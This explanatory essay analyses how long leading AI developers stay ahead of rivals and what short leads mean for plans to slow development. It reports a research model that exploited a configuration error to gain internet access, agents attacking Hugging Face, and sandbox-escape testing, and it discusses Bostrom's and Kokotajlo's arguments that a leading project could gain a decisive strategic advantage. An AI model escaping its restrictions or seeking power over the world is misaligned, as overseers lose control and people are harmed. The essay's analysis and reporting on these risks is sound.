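Public models show only part of a developer's lead. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but limited its most powerful hacking functions to approved users. A test of the public version would therefore underestimate the model's full hacking ability.

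Developers rarely disclose what they have in private, but a few dates give a rough idea of how far ahead it is.

| Model | Evidence that it existed | Public release of a comparable model | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Finished training, Aug 2022 | GPT-4, Mar 2023 | about 7 |
| o1 | Scores announced, Sep 2024 | o1, Dec 2024 | 3 |
| o3 | Scores announced, Dec 2024 | o3, Apr 2025 | 4 |
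| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited access, Apr 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Jun 2026 | about 2 |

The last comparison is the least certain, because it relies on scaling01's estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's ECI score. The last three delays are minimums, since each developer had its model for some time before announcing it. Leading developers seem to take three to six months between building a model and releasing one as good.

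Followers have unreleased models too, so the true lag is

true lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

Public lags understate the lead if leaders wait longer than followers to release their models. If the leader waits five months and the follower two, a public lag of seven months becomes a true lag of ten. Leaders probably do wait longer, because the most capable models need more safety testing and followers are under pressure to release before their models look old. But nobody has published comparable dates for Chinese developers, and a difference in waiting times of more than a few months would be surprising.

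Withholding a model can also slow followers down, because they can't train on its answers. Ho mentions this as one way for leaders to make distillation harder. It works only if other developers do the same. In the same month that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about as high as scaling01's estimate for Anthropic's model. Followers therefore soon had a model of similar quality to train on.

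A developer that withholds its best model also gives up the revenue from selling it. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Keeping its best models private for years would make such spending much harder to finance. Restricting only the dangerous functions gives up far less revenue, but followers can still learn everything else.

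### What would add up to two years?

Compute and secrecy can reinforce each other. The earlier formula for the lag assumes that followers get new methods as soon as the leader does. If they get them a year late, they need about four times as much compute for the same result, and a fourfold disadvantage costs six months. The lag in years then becomes

lag = log(compute gap) / log(16) + (delay in methods) / 2

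| Compute gap | Methods shared at once | Methods a year late | Methods two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 months | 16 months | 22 months |
| 16 times | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| 64 times | 18 months | 24 months | 30 months |
| 256 times | 24 months | 30 months | 36 months |

These figures assume that followers get no other help from the leaders. Chinese developers are four to eight months behind with a compute gap of about ten times, so distillation and similar help seem to save them two to six months. To stay two years ahead, the leaders would therefore have to block most of that help, and also either have a far larger compute advantage or keep their methods secret better than they have so far.

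The United States could get a large enough compute advantage over China by about 2028. If other Chinese chipmakers use their share of domestic memory as well as Huawei does, China would produce around 1.5 million H100-equivalents that year. Nvidia alone would produce more than 60 times as much. The gap in working compute would be smaller, because China would still have its older chips and probably some smuggled and rented ones. A 30-fold gap seems more plausible, and would put China about 15 months behind if both countries had the same methods, or 21 months behind if China got them a year late.

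The year's delay is harder to achieve. Mansfield found that details of a new product or process took that long to leak, but AI methods have usually leaked sooner. Strict controls are therefore more likely to produce a lead of 12 to 18 months than one of two years.

The estimate is sensitive to the pace of growth, because a given compute advantage amounts to a longer lead when compute grows more slowly. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, effective compute would grow tenfold a year instead of sixteenfold. A developer with 25 times less training compute than the leader, and a one-year delay in getting new methods, would then be two years behind.

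Such a lead would belong to American industry as a whole. OpenAI had only about 1.1 times as much compute as Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, and 2.8 times as much as xAI. Even the gap with xAI amounts to a lead of less than five months. Export controls don't restrict American developers, who buy chips from the same suppliers, recruit from one another and can all buy more compute if investors will pay for it.

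An American developer would need something like the 64-fold advantage in the table and a year of secrecy to lead the others by two years. It would have to gain that advantage while its rivals were allowed to buy the same chips. A government could create it by directing most of the country's compute to a single project. Otherwise, a developer could get that far ahead only if its AI systems sped up its research so much that rivals with similar compute couldn't keep up.

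## Does faster progress shorten a lead or make it matter more?

In one economic model of catching up, faster progress slightly shortens the leader's lead in time but greatly widens its lead in capability. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) introduced the model to show how education helps farmers and managers adopt new techniques sooner. Its equations can describe any follower that learns from a leader, including a company trying to match a rival's AI model.

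Let T be the leader's level of technology and A the follower's. The leader's level grows at a steady yearly rate λ, and the follower closes the gap at a rate Φ:

dA/dt = Φ × (T − A)

The follower improves faster when it is further behind, because it has more to copy. If Φ is 2 and the leader stands still, the follower closes half the gap in about four months and 86% of it in a year. If the leader keeps moving and the follower is growing more slowly, the gap widens, which speeds the follower up until both grow at the same rate. From then on,

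T / A = 1 + λ/Φ

lag in years = ln(1 + λ/Φ) / λ

Nelson and Phelps derived the first formula. The second follows from it because the lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level.

| Leader's growth rate λ | Catch-up rate Φ | Leader ahead by | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 5.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 200% | 6.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 25% | 1.3 |

When λ rises from 0.5 to 2, the leader's technology goes from growing about 65% a year to growing more than sevenfold a year. If nothing else changes, the time lag shrinks by about a fifth, but the leader goes from being 25% ahead of the follower to having twice the follower's level of technology.

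The result depends on Φ. If the leader also becomes harder to copy, so that Φ falls from 2 to 1, the lag is longer than it was before progress sped up. Even a fall to 1.4 would return the lag to its original length. If Φ instead rises as much as λ does, the lag falls to a quarter and the leader's percentage advantage stays the same. People who infer very short leads from rapid progress are therefore assuming that copying speeds up too.

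The ECI rises by a steady number of points rather than a steady percentage, so applying the model requires converting ECI points into growth in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an AI model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute grows 2.7-fold, and it treats better algorithms as equivalent to more compute. On that basis, the measured pace of 14 points a year corresponds to a λ of about 2.2. A four-month lag then implies a Φ of about 2, and an eight-month lag implies about 0.7.

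If the frontier's pace doubled to 28 points a year and Φ stayed the same, a four-month lag would shrink to 3.2 months, but the gap would grow from 4.7 points to 7.4. An eight-month lag would shrink to 5.6 months, and the gap would grow from 9.3 points to 13.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, T is knowledge that anyone can use, and it grows regardless of what the follower does. But AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so a follower can't copy everything the leader knows. The follower in the model also never invents anything, so it can never overtake the leader.

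Nelson and Phelps also describe a simpler model in which the follower is always a fixed time behind, so faster progress widens the gap but doesn't change the lag. They considered it less realistic because a wider gap makes catching up more profitable, which should speed it up. But the simpler model fits AI well in one respect, because a training run takes about three months (the figure Ho uses) however much the follower has to learn.

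For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that followers speed up as they fall behind. This is reasonable when people do the research and the follower only has to learn what others have found. But if AI does much of the research, a developer with weaker models also does weaker research, so falling behind could slow it down.

### A four-month lead at triple speed

Suppose a developer's AI becomes good enough to triple the speed of the developer's research, and a rival is four months behind. In those four months, the leader makes a year of ordinary progress, or 14 points on the ECI instead of 4.7. The rival's AI then reaches the level the leader's had at the start of the four months, and the rival's research triples in speed too.

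From that day on, the rival is where the leader was four months earlier. The lag is still four months, although the gap has tripled. The lag would stay the same even if the pace kept increasing, as long as the rival followed the same path four months later.

The lag grows if AI speeds up the rival's research less than the leader's. The table shows the lag one and two years after the leader speeds up, assuming the rival starts four months behind and the leader continues at triple speed.

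| Rival's speed after reaching the same level | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Three times normal | 4 months | 4 months |
| Twice normal | 6.7 months | 10.7 months |
| Normal | 9.3 months | 17.3 months |

A rival with fewer chips could get less from equally good AI. Ho notes that the leading companies can use more copies of the best models for their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. In April 2026 he thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not major, and he expected that to change within a few years.

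On the other hand, leaders sell their models, so rivals can often use the same AI for their own research. The leader's only exclusive advantages are then its unreleased models and its larger supply of chips.

### Could the first developer to accelerate win outright?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that faster progress could make a lead matter more. He compares the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If it lasts years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

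A leader that finishes first could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to take control of the world. It might then stop anyone else from building a comparable system. He also thinks the leader could gain this advantage without a fast takeoff. He expects progress to speed up once AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, so the same head start in months becomes a larger gap in capability.

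Rivals took a median of three and a half months to match OpenAI's records, so a developer with a typical lead would finish its takeoff before its nearest rival started only if the takeoff took less than three and a half months. For the United States to finish before China started, the takeoff would have to take less than about four to eight months. In a two-year takeoff, a rival four months behind would start when only a sixth of the leader's takeoff time had passed.

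Those who expect rivals to keep pace reply that sudden jumps in technology are rare, and that one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They expect AI progress to be more like the Industrial Revolution, with many groups improving together while trading with and stealing from one another. If one group did pull ahead, they argue, weaker ones could form a coalition against it.

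Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this gradual picture but argued that one project could still win. If AI makes technological progress 10 times faster, a three-year lead equals 30 years of progress at the old pace. If it makes progress 100 times faster, a lead of about four months is enough to equal the same 30 years. Countries have gained decisive advantages from leads of that size, and a project could protect its lead by keeping its innovations to itself.

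The argument fails if ideas also leak ten or more times as fast. In the catch-up model, Φ then rises along with λ, and the leader gets no further ahead in percentage terms. Spies and departing employees may not pass on ideas ten times faster just because AI research is ten times faster, but AI systems could make it much quicker to steal a method or reconstruct it from a published model. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later called one of the post's key arguments "importantly flawed" but offered an improved version.

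A large technical lead could have military consequences even if the leader never took over the world. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* claims that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. The claim depends on AI compressing a century of progress in military technology into less than a decade. But armies would still have to build and deploy the new weapons, which takes factories and time. A lead of one to three years is also longer than the present American lead over China.

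### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

AI already does a large share of the AI research and development at Anthropic. In September 2026 the company published an index based on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of this work by August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did at least large chunks of the work in more than 90% of cases, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

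The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic would finish the same research only about 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervising and correcting Claude takes time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that developers have no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may misjudge work done by AI.

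OpenAI's researchers also use AI much more than they did at the start of the year. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August, according to a chart described by Willison (2026). This spending shows that OpenAI considers the agents worth paying for, but like Anthropic's index, it doesn't measure how much faster research has become.

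The pace itself is more disputed. In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling. Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company has also acknowledged that its current pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. Both statements can be true if the pace has doubled only recently, since a few months of faster progress may not last.

METR's November report on Anthropic is the most direct evidence that AI is responsible for a speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration that began in late 2025. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. That would be around 11 of the 14 points a year by which Anthropic's pace has risen on Anthropic's own index. METR's guess is based on data that outsiders can't see.

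The report still changed some forecasts. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes new predictions from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project and from Paul Christiano, who has long been associated with the view that takeoff would be gradual but now expects very rapid progress soon. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many of these forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said similar things about their own pace.

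### How strong is the feedback?

AI can speed up AI research without setting off an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop with three links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research improves the algorithms again. The strength of the loop is

strength = return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × 6.5

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If the return is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when the number of researchers and chips stops growing. If it is below 1, each round of progress adds less than the one before.

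The paper sets the return to research at 1, because both growth rates have been about threefold a year. At that value, the loop is self-sustaining if each additional ECI point adds at least 15% to research effort. The paper estimates the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which makes the strength of the loop about 0.56.

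At that strength, a 10% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 5.6%, then 3.1%, and so on, for a total of about 23%. AI would therefore more than double the effect of each human improvement, but progress would still slow if human effort and compute stopped growing.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. Estimates of algorithmic progress cited in the paper go up to tenfold a year, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Combining these figures gives the following strengths, with research inputs still growing threefold a year:

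| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | AI doubles productivity | AI quadruples productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Tenfold a year | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The loop is self-sustaining only if the two highest figures are combined, and the fourfold gain is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, also warns that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Engineers' work is only one input to research, so speeding it up doesn't speed up the whole process by as much.

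Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2. He argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain is harder to get than the last, and that public measures showed no acceleration. He made the last point in September, before METR's report. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have often underestimated AI.

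A second method in Cunningham and colleagues' paper gives results closer to Naam's. It estimates the extra research effort from the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. One more ECI point raises research effort by 0.15 to 0.3 times that share, so the share would have to be at least half for the increase to reach the 15% threshold.

Agents probably account for much less than half of research spending. A junior researcher at OpenAI earns around $350,000 a year, or $1,350 per working day, so $600 a day of agents is less than a third of the two costs combined. Including the cost of experiments would make the share smaller. If the share were 10%, the loop's strength would be 0.1 to 0.2, the same as Naam's estimate implies. But OpenAI's spending on agents roughly quadrupled over the summer, and the 0.15 to 0.3 range comes from a 2023 study of much weaker models.

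The loop is therefore probably not self-sustaining yet, but it is getting stronger. In METR (2026), a short note on the paper, two of the paper's authors say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress. Better data may have to come from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as patchy and almost entirely dependent on what companies choose to release.

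An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, because the other step still costs as much. Making the first step another ten times cheaper raises this to just under two.

A leader that slowed after such a spurt would lose some of its advantage. In the catch-up model with Φ at 2, if λ falls back from 2 to 0.5, the gap shrinks halfway back to its old size in just over three months.

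### Who would gain most from faster research?

Cunningham and colleagues warn that small technical leads could turn into large differences in power. Leading developers seem to have private models three to six months ahead of their public ones, or 3.5 to 7 points at the usual pace. At their estimate of 9% a point, such a model would make its developer's research roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as productive as that of a rival using the public version. This is probably an upper estimate, since the 9% figure is likely to be too high.

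That advantage would matter less among the leaders, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have private models and all seem to be speeding up. *2027*, by an anonymous blogger called The Random Archivist, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was already helping it train and release models faster. The blogger also reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement in November. The companies are describing their own products, but these statements give no sign that only one of the three is accelerating.

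Chinese and open-weight developers are more likely to fall behind, because they have fewer chips to run AI researchers on and may lack access to the best models. The public index should eventually show whether this is happening. If followers speed up as much as the leaders, the gap in points will widen while the lag in months stays about the same. If AI helps the leaders more, the lag will lengthen too. There are too few measurements from autumn 2026 to tell which is happening.

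## What do short leads mean for plans to slow down?

One popular plan for making AI safer is for a careful developer, or a group of them, to get ahead of less careful rivals, then slow down and work on safety before building stronger models. For example, they could make their existing models harder to misuse. The length of their lead limits how long they can go slowly without falling behind.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race with no time for precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Its withdrawal from the race would give the leader more time. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even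 chance of success in the next two years".

Leads of a few months make that promise hard to apply. Rivals took a median of three and a half months to match OpenAI's records. If the leader expected to reach AGI in 24 months, a rival on the same path would expect to get there in 27 or 28. OpenAI would then struggle to tell which to help. OpenAI's withdrawal would also give the leader little extra time if a third company were close behind.

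Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, explicitly ties slowing down to having a lead. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under that version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that pauses alone may let a less careful developer take the lead. But if every leading developer followed this rule while they were all within a few months of one another, none would pause, however worried they were.

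### How much delay can a lead buy?

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing down anyway in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. He wanted developers to improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

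Amodei accepts that the second step can go only so far without the third. Qian quotes him as writing that a slowdown among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian regimes, above all China. If democracies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and Chinese developers keep moving at the normal American pace. If the Americans stop, China catches up in seven months. If they continue at half speed, China catches up in 14 months, but the Americans make seven months of ordinary progress in that time. A gentler slowdown therefore lasts longer, but it still delays the next models by only seven months.

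Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Most measurements from 2026 put China four to eight months behind. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's seven-month average to allow for unreleased models. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Even the longest lead in that range would cover only one year.

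The lag on Epoch's index was longest in May 2024, at 14 months. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. The lead was therefore longest when developers had less to gain from using it to slow down.

He would try to get the remaining time by lengthening the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports chip controls, better protection against model theft and measures against distillation. If strict controls produced a lead of 12 to 18 months, that lead could cover the first of his two years but not all of the second.

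### Would China keep going at full speed?

Opponents think even a short slowdown would be self-defeating. President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. This objection is strongest if Chinese developers would continue at full speed when American ones slowed down.

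Let L be the American lead in months. Let f be the American speed during the slowdown and s the Chinese speed, both as fractions of the normal American pace. If s is greater than f, then

months until China draws level = L / (s − f)

months of delay gained = (1 − f) × L / (s − f)

The table assumes a seven-month lead.

| American speed | Chinese speed | Months until China draws level | Months of delay gained |
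|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 7 | 7 |
| Half | Full | 14 | 7 |
| Stopped | Three-quarters | 9 | 9 |
| Half | Three-quarters | 28 | 14 |
| Half | Half | Never | 6 for every year |

Chinese developers have recently improved about as fast as American ones, but they had American models to learn from. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. For example, Chinese developers can buy training data more cheaply a few months after the leaders did. They get less of this help as they catch up.

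The catch-up model gives a rough idea of how much Chinese developers might slow down if American developers halted. In that model, a follower eight months behind would make only a little over four months of progress during an eight-month American halt. Real Chinese developers would probably slow down less, because they also invent methods of their own. Parrack gets a similar figure by comparing compute. He estimates that a leading American developer with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so it could run at just over half speed and still keep pace with that counterpart.

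If these estimates are right, American developers could slow down a great deal without losing their lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz also thinks Amodei understates the lead, especially if the question is whether China could push the frontier much further by itself. But Chinese developers wouldn't slow down straight away, because they could keep learning from models that American companies had already released. Parrack says his argument could fail, for example if China pooled its chips and American companies couldn't.

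A developer can also give up some of its lead by diverting compute rather than by waiting. Under the earlier formula relating compute to lag, diverting half of America's compute to safety research or serving customers would shorten its lead by only about three months. Parrack adds that a slower pace would give developers time to secure their models, since a lead is worth little if China can steal the parameters.

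### Do short leads make an agreement necessary?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project instead concludes from the short lead that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

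Amodei proposes much smaller measures. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out principles for legislation. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Lifland's project estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The delays would fit within the present lead over China, but they are far shorter than a year or two.

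If both sides slowed down equally, the lead would no longer limit how long they could delay. But the shorter the lead, the sooner inspectors would have to detect cheating. If American developers stopped while Chinese developers secretly continued at full speed, the Chinese developers would catch up in seven months. Amodei acknowledges the risk of secret non-compliance, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Even American companies might need limited exemptions from competition law to agree to slow down together.

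China has shown little interest in plans to slow down so far. The state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Kendra Schaefer, who researches Chinese technology policy, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. An AI dialogue between the two governments was due to begin in November.

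Amodei wants to keep restricting chips while negotiating, which makes these talks harder in one respect. The restrictions lengthen the American lead, but they also support the Chinese complaint that the United States wants to hold China back. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

### Would any lead feel large enough?

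Qian doubts that a longer lead would bring about a slowdown. Several people in Washington told her that tighter chip controls and defences against distillation would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable slowing down. None could say how large a lead would be enough. She infers from American policy that the answer is always "the larger, the better".

She calls this a psychological problem more than a capability problem. Evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet commentators keep describing China as catching up or about to win. She thinks they often mistake plans for achievements. Even when measurements show a comfortable lead in models, people can always point to another area where China looks strong. "Get ahead first" then becomes a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

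The reaction to Kimi K3 supports her. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models. But on Epoch's index, Kimi K3 was more than four months behind.

Some of the anxiety is reasonable, however. Estimates of the lag differ by several months, and a government that delayed its work by seven months when it led by only four would lose first place. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of the same length may also matter more than it used to. Qian's evidence comes largely from conversations and public debate, so it can't show what officials would do if they had a two-year lead. Officials could make her prediction easier to test by naming the lead they need before they try to get it.

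### What happened when developers paused?

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in 2026, which gives a partial test of whether a short slowdown costs a developer its position.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
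| OpenAI, from 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Security testing | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The second pause came after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October.

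OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to slow down without a large lead. OpenAI paused in August, while Anthropic held first place on Epoch's index. When Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, it was only about three points ahead of OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index. According to the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

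Despite its August pause, OpenAI took first place on Epoch's index with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It lost first place to Anthropic on 9 November, less than six weeks after its second pause ended. At the usual rate of progress, though, 25 days of lost training is worth about one ECI point, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored eight points more than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra may have mattered more, because that model might have kept it in first place for longer.

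OpenAI's release dates show no obvious setback either. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, within the range of 28 to 133 days between OpenAI's earlier record-setting models. The pauses may still have caused a small setback, because the index can't reliably detect a loss of one point.

Chinese developers made no visible gain, since the lags Epoch measured in the autumn were no shorter than Kimi K3's lag in July. But the tests differed, and new defences against distillation and limits on renting chips arrived in the same months, so nobody can isolate the effect of the pauses.

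OpenAI got some safety work done in 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws before training resumed. A lead of a few months leaves ample time for repairs like these, but not for the research that Lifland thinks will take years.

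Anthropic's delay is a more deliberate attempt to trade speed for safety, because no incident prompted it. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to working on safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes them harder to steal.

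Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Models gain 1.6 ECI points in that time at the usual pace, or about 3.3 at the faster rate that METR found inside Anthropic. Lifland's project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Investors seemed unworried, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

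It is too early to know whether rivals will benefit. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 before it announced the delay, so any disadvantage will show up only in a later model. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January.
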